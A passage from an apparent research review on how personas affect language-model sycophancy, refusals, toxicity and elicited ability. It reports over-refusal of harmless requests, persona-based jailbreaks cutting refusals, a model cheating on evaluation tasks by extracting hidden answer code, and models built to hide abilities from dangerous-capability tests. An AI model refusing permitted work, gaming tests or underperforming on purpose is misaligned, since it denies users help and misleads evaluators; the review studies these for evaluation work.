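A model can also stop agreeing with a false claim without correcting it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search queries, with "uncertain" as a third option. When the user held a false belief, an instruction to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. It did not raise accuracy for DeepSeek or Doubao, and some of their correct answers changed to "uncertain". A skeptical persona could also reduce agreement without increasing corrections, which would look like an improvement in a study that measured only agreement.

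Training a model to be skeptical carries a similar risk. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test using 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. The user then gave the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". The researchers found that models trained simply to distrust users could reject these corrections. Three models trained with the researchers' own method, which teaches a model to reason about the claim, accepted between 64.8 and 79.6 percent of them. No comparable test exists for a persona prompt such as "you are a blunt skeptic".

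## Do personas make a model refuse more or behave less safely?

A safety test that uses only harmful requests has the same weakness as a sycophancy test that uses only false claims, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Measuring safety therefore takes two error rates:

unsafe compliance = harmful requests answered ÷ all harmful requests

false refusal = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

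A persona that only makes a model more cautious should lower unsafe compliance and raise false refusal. If a persona also makes the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, both rates could rise. The table shows a hypothetical model that receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | No persona | Cautious persona | Confusing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 4 | 18 |
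| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Total refusals | 95 | 111 | 94 |

With the confusing persona, the model makes twice as many errors as with no persona, but the total number of refusals hardly changes. An overall refusal rate alone would therefore not show the increase in errors.

### The Safety Monitor

One of the twelve personas in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* is the "Safety Monitor". Its longest version describes a risk specialist who keeps "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content" but avoids refusing harmless requests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks designed to get around a model's safety training, this persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. The figures seem to be for Qwen2.5-7B.

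The researchers used only 79 of these attacks, and the model refused 56 with the persona and 42 without it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 33 points, although it would probably be narrower if it accounted for both conditions using the same attacks. The shortest version of the persona, "You are a safety monitor", raised the refusal rate by 8.9 points, or seven attacks. The label alone therefore produced half of the gain, and the rest came from a longer text that partly tells the model what to refuse.

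The next table gives refusal rates, in percent, for five models on three sets of harmful requests. Each cell lists the rate with the model's default settings, then the rate for the Safety Monitor.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 / 66.8 | 55.7 / 69.6 | 63.2 / 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 / 79.0 | 19.0 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5 / 96.0 | 68.4 / 68.4 | 93.6 / 97.8 |
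| R1-Llama-8B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

This comparison uses Qwen's default rate on JailbreakBench, 55.7 percent, rather than its rate with an empty system prompt, 53.2 percent. The persona helped Llama on all three sets and Qwen mainly on JailbreakBench. Mistral already refused most requests on the other two sets, so it had little room to improve there.

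Most expert personas probably have much less effect on refusals. Refusal rates averaged over all twelve personas differed from the default by at most 3.2 points in the three ordinary chat models. That average includes the Safety Monitor and a persona described as compliant, whose effects may partly cancel out.

The two R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained further on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that this further training contained no safety examples and erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving none for a persona to strengthen.

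That may be right, but the method could also produce zeros. The researchers cut off every response after 256 tokens, so a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before refusing. Each model also normally judged whether its own responses were refusals, so a model that always answered "no" would score zero. Self-grading could also help explain why Mistral appears to refuse far more than Llama, even though only Llama has a default system prompt about safety. Comparisons within a single model are more reliable, because the same judge graded both conditions.

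The study didn't measure false refusals, so it can't show whether the Safety Monitor followed the instruction to avoid them. Even a small increase could matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Raising the refusal rate for harmful requests by 17.7 percentage points would block about 18 more of them, while raising the false refusal rate by one point would block 99 more harmless requests. A developer might accept that tradeoff if the harmful answers were dangerous enough, but would need to know how much both rates changed to decide.

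### Fictional characters in long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how often seven models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with unsafe ones while playing fictional characters such as HAL 9000. They used XSTest, a set of 450 short requests. Some are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python script, and others are similar but unsafe.

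The researchers also tested how safety changes as a conversation goes on. Each model first held conversations of more than 100 rounds as each of eight characters and with no persona. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others were ordinary tasks taken from real users, such as planning a trip to Lyon or finding a shortbread recipe. To save resources, the researchers cut the finished conversations at ten points and asked the test questions there, rather than holding a new conversation for every question. The earliest point was before the conversation began.

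At that point, the characters made more errors of both kinds than the same models did without a persona. The two rates then changed as follows.

| | At the start | Later, after interview questions | Later, after ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unsafe requests | Below baseline | Rises | Rises, but less |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Above baseline | Rises further | Falls |

In long conversations, models playing characters refused unsafe requests about as often as the baseline did, or more often. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the persona fading. The models sounded less and less like their characters, especially during ordinary tasks, and went back to behaving like the default assistant.

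This explanation fits three of the four trends. It doesn't fit the rise in false refusals during interviews. A return to the default should have lowered them, unless the interviews also made the default assistant refuse more. In one example, Gemma 3 27B played Mary Sibley, a character involved in witchcraft, and was asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show. It gave advice at the start, but after 102 rounds of questions it refused, "even for a fictional TV show".

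Some false refusals come from the character rather than from caution. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied as the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff that it was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". With no persona, the model described where Minnie lives. HAL 9000's persona description includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." ChatGPT-3.5's abstentions as a religious person also came from the character.

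The measure of unsafe compliance has a similar problem. The judge model counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined, so jokes and misunderstandings counted as compliance. For example, when Gemma 3 4B was playing Michael Scott, the clueless manager from *The Office*, and was asked how to "snipe" a local politician, it replied that this meant exposing the politician, not hurting anyone. The reply wouldn't help an attacker, but it raises the persona's unsafe compliance rate. The judge's decisions matched a human rater's on 98 percent of a sample of 50, so it applied the rule accurately, but the rule defines compliance broadly. Other replies contained violent content, including one in the voice of the vampire Lestat, so the broad definition doesn't explain the whole increase.

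Some of XSTest's labels are also debatable. For example, it labels the question "What kind of drug is crack?" as unsafe. Gemma refused to answer it after a long interview, which the study's measure counts as safer than the answer Gemma gave after a long series of ordinary tasks. That answer named the drug and described its dangers, and many people would consider it responsible.

The results from the start of the conversation are probably the most relevant to ordinary use, because most users would stop long before the persona had faded that much. Conversations of more than 100 rounds are longer than 99.99 percent of the real chats in the WildChat collection. The gap between characters and baseline was smaller in larger models but remained significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one proprietary model tested. Several of the eight characters were villains or schemers, so a model playing a cardiologist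 may have error rates closer to the baseline.

### Toxic replies in 2023

Concern about personas and safety goes back to the first months of ChatGPT. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested 90 personas on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The personas included politicians, athletes, dictators and simple descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers mostly asked the model for negative statements about countries, religions, professions and other groups. They recorded how often it responded and used an automated classifier to score the toxicity of its responses from 0 to 1, keeping the highest score from several attempts.

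| Persona | Chance of responding | Toxicity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 52% | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 86% | 0.40 |

The paper's best-known finding is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. That figure covers only the requests the model responded to, and the "bad person" persona also made it respond about seven times as often. Multiplying the toxicity score by the response rate gives 0.014 with no persona and 0.60 for the bad person, so the total amount of toxic text could have risen about fortyfold. This estimate is rough because the toxicity scores are maximums, not averages.

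Separating the columns also shows that milder personas mainly changed the model's willingness to respond. When the model played a businessperson, its responses were only slightly more toxic than with no persona, but it responded four times as often. The "normal person" result is perhaps the most surprising. Offensive responses are at least consistent with an instruction to play a bad person, but "a normal person" implies nothing harmful and gives the model no reason to refuse less, yet it responded almost three times as often as it did by default.

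Deshpande and colleagues included no matching set of harmless requests, so their results say nothing about false refusals.

### Refusals in later models

Later models still refuse less in some persona experiments, but the size of the drop varies widely. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in three commercial models while building a dataset to train hate-speech detectors. Their personas are more detailed than demographic labels, describing a speaker's attitudes, background and way of talking.

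| Model | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

The personas can't take all the credit for these drops, because the persona prompts also presented the request differently.

The requests may have differed too. The paper says the comparison covered 3,400 prompts per condition. However, all three persona figures match, to the decimal, the share of prompts without a usable answer in the main run of 155,380 prompts per model. Half of the prompts in that run asked for positive views of a group, which there is much less reason to refuse. If the figures come from the main run, some of the drop is due to including these prompts.

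The drop in refusals also overstates the increase in harm, because most of the additional answers were not hate speech by the automated judges' standard. In the main run, at least four of the six judges labeled 3.6 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers as hate speech, 3.9 percent of Gemini's and 4.3 percent of Claude's. The GPT-4o-mini figure is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives rates of 6.8 and 21.3 percent for the two groups of personas used with that model, which can't average to 3.6. Even at those higher rates, most answers were not labeled hate speech.

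The wide gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku makes it hard to predict how a newer model would behave. On the mechanism, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a persona signal inside a model can suppress refusal, at least in two small open-weight models.

### Fewer refusals on a harmless task

Fewer refusals are an improvement if the requests were harmless. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one in which participants divide points between members of their own group and another group. People tend to favor their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused the point-dividing task so often that refusal became the main finding.

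Bose then added a one-sentence persona that was either warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, or skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement. Both personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona, so temperament is probably not the cause. Perhaps any persona makes the task look like a part in a game, while without one it looks like a request to discriminate between groups. The result comes from only one model and one task.

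The change in refusals makes it harder to study favoritism, the experiment's original purpose, because favoritism can be measured only when the model divides the points. If a persona leads the model to answer trials it would otherwise have refused, average favoritism could change even if the model would have divided the points the same way without the persona. Bose calls this problem "safety selection". It affects any study that compares personas' opinions or biases and leaves out refusals.

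The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether the persona adds sensitive content to the request. The demographic personas that raised false refusals in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' labeling tasks introduced race and religion, while Bose's personas added nothing sensitive.

Descriptions of the user can also increase refusals. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models as agents and gave some of them a short biography of the user, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. With this information, most models refused harmful tasks more often, but several also refused harmless ones more often. When the harmful tasks came with a jailbreak, the information restored refusals in some models but not in others.

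Baseline refusal rates varied widely among the more recent models in the same experiment. With no information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks, GPT 5.2 refused 11.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent.

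## Do personas reach hidden ability or only change how the model answers?

A persona that stops a model from refusing can raise its test score without making it any better at the task. An expert persona is supposed to bring out latent ability, but it may change only how the model answers. A higher score fits both explanations, so researchers need comparisons in which the two predict different results.

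### Four comparisons

| Compare the expert persona with | If expert identity brings out ability | If it changes only how the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated persona | The matching expert does better | No difference |
| Neutral text of the same length | The expert does better | No difference |
| The same persona in a stronger model | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |
| Several attempts with an ordinary prompt | The expert does better | No difference |

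The neutral text is needed because any addition to a prompt can affect the answer, for instance by making the model write more before answering. Repeated attempts matter because a model gives different answers to the same question, and some will be right by luck.

Comparisons with stronger models are the least decisive. If a persona stops helping in a stronger model, there may never have been any hidden ability, or newer training may have taught the model to show it without a persona. Ji and colleagues found that a role made most of their models' answers more detailed whether or not they were correct, so added detail doesn't settle the question either.

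### Matched, mismatched and generic prompts

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) ran the first two comparisons on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The expert prompts came from an open-source collection of 503 professional profiles. A typical profile covers a profession's methods, tools, common errors and reporting standards in about 2,500 words. The model answered 4,488 science questions from nine tests under five system prompts, and a program graded the answers.

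The table shows how much the average score on the nine tests changed from the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." Only the last figure appears directly in the paper, and the others are calculated from its rounded comparisons.

| System prompt | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General guide to scientific rigor | +0.3 |
| One-sentence matching role | −0.1 |
| Full profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 |
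| Full matching profile | −0.6 |

The 95 percent interval for the matching profile is −1.5 to +0.2, so a meaningful average gain on these tests is unlikely. A chemist's manual was no more useful for chemistry questions than an equally long manual for another profession. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company behind the profiles, and so had reason to hope for a gain.

The same experiment produced a large gain that had nothing to do with expertise. On one test, 27.9 percent of the first calls with the short baseline prompt failed because of provider errors, compared with 1.2 percent for the matching profile. With failed calls counted as wrong answers, the baseline scored 54.0 percent and the matching profile 71.6 percent. The unrelated profile scored 71.9 percent and the general guide 72.2 percent, so the 17.6-point gain came from calls with the longer prompts failing less often, for reasons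 that remain unclear. Comparing only the baseline and the matching profile could have made the gain look like an effect of the profile's expertise.

Kassis also gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools. It solved 56.7 percent with the baseline prompt and 46.7 percent with a bioinformatician's profile. Much of the drop came from the model running out of time or tokens, because the application sent the long profile again at every step. In the first of three rounds, the model's success rate on the problems it finished was almost the same with both prompts.

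These results cover only one model, Gemini, which reasoned before answering under every prompt. So they can't show what happens when a persona gets a model to reason where it otherwise wouldn't.

### Picking the best persona afterwards

Some of the most impressive evidence for hidden ability comes from giving a model many personas and keeping the best answer to each question. Zheng and colleagues did this with their 162 roles. No role reliably improved accuracy overall, but accuracy rose significantly when they counted a question as correct if any role had answered it correctly.

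This looks as if the model had the knowledge all along and needed the right role to reach it. However, the same thing would happen if the roles did nothing except make the answers vary. Suppose that each prompt has a 30 percent chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k prompts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ᵏ

| Number of prompts | At least one right |
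|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

If a question counts as correct when any of ten prompts gets the right answer, the score rises from 30 to 97 percent, even though no prompt is better than any other. Random guessing among four options would score 94 percent by the same measure. Someone who doesn't know the right answer gains nothing from this, because they still have to choose one of the ten replies.

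The inflation would be smaller with real personas than in this example because their answers aren't independent. Zheng and colleagues found that most roles got much the same questions right and wrong. Researchers could measure the inflation by asking each question 162 times without a persona, either alone or with a different irrelevant sentence before it each time, and keeping the best answer in the same way.

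If expertise were responsible, it should also be possible to predict which role would work. A lawyer should work best on a law question, or a program should at least be able to learn which role does. Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a role on the largest model from each of their four families. One program identified a question's field correctly 78.1 percent of the time, then chose the role that had done best on other questions in that field. Another tried to predict the successful roles directly. Most methods were only slightly better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they were worse.

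The same problem affects *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Llama 3 8B different personalities by changing its internal activity, and built a system to choose among them. For each new question, the system finds the most similar old question and recommends every personality that solved it. The researchers counted a success if any recommended personality solved the new question. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, this raised the score from 54.1 percent to 78.7 percent.

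That comparison is between several attempts and one. It doesn't show that a user could get 78.7 percent, because the system doesn't identify which recommended answer to use. The model also scored 54.1 percent with no added personality, so no single personality improved its score. The same was true on two of the other five tests.

A set of personas could still help by making the answers more varied. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) includes roles among several ways to vary a prompt, and reports that more problems get at least one right answer when the attempts are less alike. Repeated attempts with one prompt can be nearly identical, and *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem in models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Using several personas might therefore work better than repeating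 one prompt in newer models, even if the personas add no useful expertise. Personas unrelated to the task would be a good control, since they also add variety.

### Choosing between two answers

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, tested a way to choose between an answer given with a persona and one given without, when the right answer isn't known. A model first suggests a job suited to the question. It then answers the question twice, once with that job as its persona and once with no persona. Finally, the model picks one of the two answers. It compares them in both orders, because models often pick whichever answer comes first, and tries again if the two verdicts disagree.

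On the math questions in AQuA, adding the persona corrected 40 wrong answers and made 35 correct ones wrong. The model, apparently Llama 3 8B, got 51.2 percent right without the persona and 53.1 percent with it. A perfect evaluator would have reached 66.9 percent. The actual evaluator averaged 54.1 percent over three runs, so it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Some of the 75 changes probably had nothing to do with the persona, because a second run without it would also have changed some answers. The researchers don't report how many.

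They compared their method with voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. Both methods called the model roughly four to six times per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AQuA and on a task about tracking swapped objects.

| | GPT-4, AQuA | GPT-4, objects | GPT-3.5, AQuA | GPT-3.5, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, one answer | 68.2 | 46.0 | 62.6 | 34.7 |
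| Persona, one answer | 74.8 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| No persona, vote | 70.9 | 46.0 | 66.1 | 34.0 |
| Persona, vote | 73.2 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 33.7 |
| Evaluator's choice | 76.9 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 42.2 |

The evaluator did best in every column, but its instructions require it to solve the question itself before comparing the two solutions. This adds another attempt, possibly a more careful one, so the result doesn't necessarily show the value of combining a persona answer with a neutral one. The comparison should have included the same evaluator choosing between two answers written without a persona.

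GPT-4's results on swapped objects are better evidence for latent capability. With a persona, a single answer was right 58.8 percent of the time, while voting over several answers without a persona left accuracy at 46.0 percent, so the persona must have changed something that voting did not.

The results in the other columns are less clear. On AQuA, GPT-3.5 scored higher when it voted without a persona than when it gave a single answer with one. On swapped objects, voting lowered its persona score by 6.5 points. These scores also vary between runs. On one task, the evaluator's average score was higher than the score the researchers report for a perfect evaluator, which is possible only if the two figures come from different runs.

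### A gain of 73 points

The best evidence that personas reach hidden ability is GPT-4's score on joining the last letters of four names. In Kim and colleagues' tests, its accuracy rose from 19.8 percent without a persona to 92.8 percent with one. The persona prompt was only "You are a" followed by a job that GPT-4 had suggested, and a job title can't teach a model to find the last letter of a name.

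GPT-4 gained 73 points with a persona on a task with a definite answer. Luck and generous grading can't plausibly explain a gain that large, so the model clearly had an ability it wasn't using. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 86.4 percent without a persona and 86.1 percent with one. A persona therefore seems to help when a model's default approach to a task is bad, and to make no difference when that approach already works.

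The persona probably worked by getting the model to write out its steps, which is also the likely explanation for what Kong and colleagues found when they gave an older version of ChatGPT the same task. The persona was therefore an effective way to bring out the ability, though other ways may have worked too.

In this case, both hypotheses are partly right. The persona changed how the model answered, and answering that way brought out ability that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Kim and colleagues didn't test a persona with an unrelated job or a neutral sentence on this task, so it's unclear whether the model had to be told it was an expert.

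In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu and colleagues compared personas that matched the task with unrelated ones in the two R1 models, which already reason at length. On average, all twelve personas improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science questions. Even the writing persona helped with coding, and the safety persona helped with science. Matching experts did about as well as randomly chosen personas, or slightly worse according to one of the paper's summaries.

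The researchers infer that identity doesn't matter, and that any long, structured text prompts these models to reason the way they learned from DeepSeek-R1. They point out that reasoning, coding and science were prominent in that training, while scores for writing, roleplay and humanities fell. The results count against expertise as the cause, but they are weaker evidence for length, because the researchers compared personas only with each other and not with neutral text. Math isn't among the improved categories, which is odd if the personas were improving reasoning in general. The scores also come from the same small, model-graded benchmark as the paper's other results on written answers.

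Kassis's results suggest that extra reasoning doesn't always help. The long matching profiles made Gemini write 1.5 to 2.3 times as much text, counting its reasoning, but didn't change its accuracy. Perhaps Gemini was already reasoning enough for these questions, while the smaller R1 models were not.

### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also tested how the effect of a personality changes with model size, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found neurons that were more active in text showing a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits, then strengthened or weakened those neurons while the model answered, instead of using persona prompts.

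The effects on multistep reasoning and grade-school math were largest in the 7-billion-parameter model and close to noise in the largest model. The effects on following instructions remained large at every size. The researchers suggest that larger models reason more robustly, so a change of personality no longer disrupts their reasoning.

This fits the view that, in capable models, personas mostly change how the model answers. Some caution is needed, though, because a model with 14 billion parameters is small by current standards and the effects on reasoning grew before they shrank.

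The other problem is that opposite personalities often had the same effect. In four models of similar size, all ten personality settings improved instruction-following, by 11 to 15 points on average, and made multistep reasoning worse. If high and low conscientiousness both help a model follow instructions, conscientiousness is probably not the reason. The intervention itself may have changed how the models respond. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding a role to the prompt made all eight models worse at following rules.

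### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for each correct answer to problems that a program can check, such as math and coding. RLVR could make personas less useful because it directly strengthens whatever way of answering leads to correct results.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school math. One copy received ordinary RLVR. Another received the same training with a randomly chosen persona before each problem, a method the researchers call PerMix-RLVR. They then gave each copy 16 new personas, including experts and people with various education levels, jobs and character traits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a harder set of math problems.

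| Training | Worst persona | Average | Best persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| RLVR with personas | 41.0 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

Before this training, the best persona scored only 3.5 points above the average, while the worst scored almost 14 points below it. After ordinary RLVR, the average persona scored slightly higher than the best one had before, so a user would have gained more from switching to the trained model than from searching for the ideal persona.

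The researchers conclude that RLVR makes models less sensitive to personas, but their controlled test supports this only weakly for ordinary RLVR. They divide the worst persona's score by the best persona's, so that 1 means no difference. This ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.68 on MATH500, hardly changed on the grade-school problems, and fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on easy coding problems. Including personas in the training improved the ratio more, and more consistently.

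They also compare published models and find that the Qwen3 family is steadier across personas than Llama 3 or Gemma 3. But only the largest Qwen3 model they tested was itself trained with RLVR. The smaller ones learned from larger models' answers, and the three families differ in many other ways.

A mathematical model in the paper helps explain how rewards for correct answers could narrow the gap between personas. Let μ be the original model's chance of answering a problem correctly with a certain persona. After idealized training with personas, the chance becomes:

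Kμ ÷ (Kμ + 1 − μ)

K is greater than 1 and grows when the training allows the model to change more. If K is 10, a persona's chance of success rises from 30 to 81 percent, or from 50 to 91 percent. The weaker persona gains more because it has more room to improve. The formula can't raise a chance of zero, so it describes training that makes existing successes more common but doesn't create new ones.

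This mathematical model assumes that a persona affects the reasoning only by changing its style. The results are compatible with that assumption, but the model isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

A steadier score can also mean that the model is ignoring its persona. Oh and colleagues had the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solve math problems as a kindergartener. A judge model found Llama's answers more childlike in 50.2 percent of comparisons and Qwen's in 33 percent; the rest were ties. The models in RoleCapBench also kept solving advanced problems while playing a small child. Training with personas reduced this failure to stay in character, since it improved both the worst math score and a separate measure of role-playing.

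Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model should ideally be competent without being told to act as an expert. If training achieves this, expert personas will stop improving accuracy, even if they brought out real ability in earlier models. The lack of a gain in Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore weak evidence about what personas did in GPT-4.

### Looking inside the network

Experiments on a network's internal activity can show whether persona and knowledge depend on the same parts of the model. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built on persona vectors, a method Anthropic researchers developed in 2025. They recorded a model's average activity under prompts that called for a trait, such as humor or malice, and subtracted its average activity under neutral prompts. The difference is the persona vector, which they can add to the network's activity to strengthen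 the trait or subtract to weaken it.

They traced this pattern to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in one layer contributed the most for all six traits they studied. They then gave Qwen a persona prompt and zeroed the output of these heads and similar ones in other layers. The persona largely disappeared, but the model's MMLU score stayed about the same. Removing random heads didn't have this effect on the persona.

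This is the most direct evidence that a model can lose a persona without losing its factual knowledge. However, none of the six traits was an expert identity. The result shows that Qwen doesn't need these heads to answer exam questions, but an expert prompt might still use them, or others, to bring out hidden ability.

MMLU may also be too crude a measure. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened traits by adding the pattern to the network's main flow of information, MMLU scores hardly moved, even at settings where the written answers had become incoherent. A model can therefore keep its multiple-choice score while its written answers get much worse. Style and knowledge were also less cleanly separated for harmful traits, and in two larger models the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

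Lu and colleagues instead prevented models from moving far from the default assistant. Their "assistant axis" is the difference between a network's average activity as the assistant and its average activity in other roles. Whenever a model's activity along this axis fell below a fixed minimum, they raised it to that minimum. This cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 percent, with almost no change in scores for general knowledge, math, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

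The models could evidently do well on those tests without leaving the assistant's usual range. But the researchers chose this minimum, and the layers where they applied it, partly because the scores held up. The analyst and consultant personas also lie close to the assistant on this axis, so the restriction might leave an expert persona mostly intact. If an expert persona does bring out ability, it may do so without moving the model far along the axis.

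Differences between roles account for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the three networks' activity during ordinary conversations. That share is substantial, but it doesn't measure how much ability depends on the role. Tone can change activity a lot, and a small change in activity could be enough to switch an answer from wrong to right.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured the model's internal signal for true and false statements, which is closer to knowledge. Prompted personas hardly changed this signal, but training Llama 3.3 70B more intensively to be a particular historical figure had a larger effect. After that training, the model stood by the figure's false beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent after simpler training on answers in character, and the internal signal also shifted further. A persona can therefore change more than how the model answers,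 but in these experiments that took training rather than a prompt.

Even this doesn't rule out latent capability. GPT-4 had to work through steps to join the last letters of four names, but it didn't have to represent any fact differently. A signal that separates true statements from false ones might therefore look the same whether or not the model worked through the task. A more direct test would take questions that a model gets wrong by default and right as an expert, and check whether its internal activity already indicates the right answer without the persona. If it does, the persona affects only whether the model gives that answer. If the right answer appears only during the reasoning that follows the persona, the next step would be to test whether an unrelated persona or a plain request to reason also produces it.

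## How should people who test models use personas?

People test language models mainly to learn what they can do (capability) and what they tend to do (propensity). Testing whether a model can find security holes in software measures capability, while testing whether it flatters users or cheats on tasks measures propensity. A persona is one of several tools for getting a model to show its capabilities, but in a propensity test it means the tester is measuring the persona's behavior rather than the model's own.

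### Capability and propensity

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt. For translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability the test is supposed to measure.

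Under this definition, one persona that works shows that a model has an ability, but testers can't rule the ability out however many personas fail. Question-specific personas such as "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" also give the model a hint, so they fall somewhere between the translator and the dictionary.

Testing propensity is different because no single prompt reveals a model's "true" behavior. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's readiness to write negative statements depended heavily on the persona. Each result describes a model with a particular prompt, and which result matters depends on how people will use the model. If an airline deploys a model as a cheerful agent called Sam, testers should use Sam's full system prompt. If customers can write their own prompts, testers should try a range of likely personas and report each result separately, because the average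 can look good even if the model behaves badly with one persona.

Some users will pick a persona to get around a model's safety training. Testers who search for the worst persona measure what a determined user could make the model do, which is closer to a capability test. The result is useful, but it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

A single test can also mix capability and propensity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them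 as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three robust. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A persona could therefore change a model's capability score by making it more or less willing to cheat, even if its skill stayed the same.

### Under-elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the ability it has, and under-elicitation means that a test has missed some of that ability. Under-elicitation is most serious in tests of dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes how developers use these tests. Developers first set a capability threshold, which is the level at which access to the model would significantly help someone cause severe harm. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue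 that it isn't able to cause that harm and needs no additional safeguards. This argument fails if the model had the ability but the testers didn't bring it out.

Testers want the score a model could reach with as much extra training, prompting and computing power as a motivated attacker would use. One reason is that someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose parameters are public, can easily remove its safeguards with further training. Another is that users may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities after release, when the developer has already chosen the safeguards. Actively drawing out these abilities also helps testers check that nobody has altered the model to fail the tests while keeping the abilities they measure.

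A Google project raised a model's scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using tools and written reasoning among other techniques. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the model could then exploit 71 percent of one set of vulnerabilities on its first attempt, and all of them with several attempts. Testers who had used only a simple prompt would have badly underestimated the model. A better persona would probably not have helped them much, because the model needed a way to run code and see the results.

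It's hard to know when to stop trying new techniques, because another one could always raise the score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore concludes that testing can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it would be too conservative for developers to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they leave open how much effort is enough.

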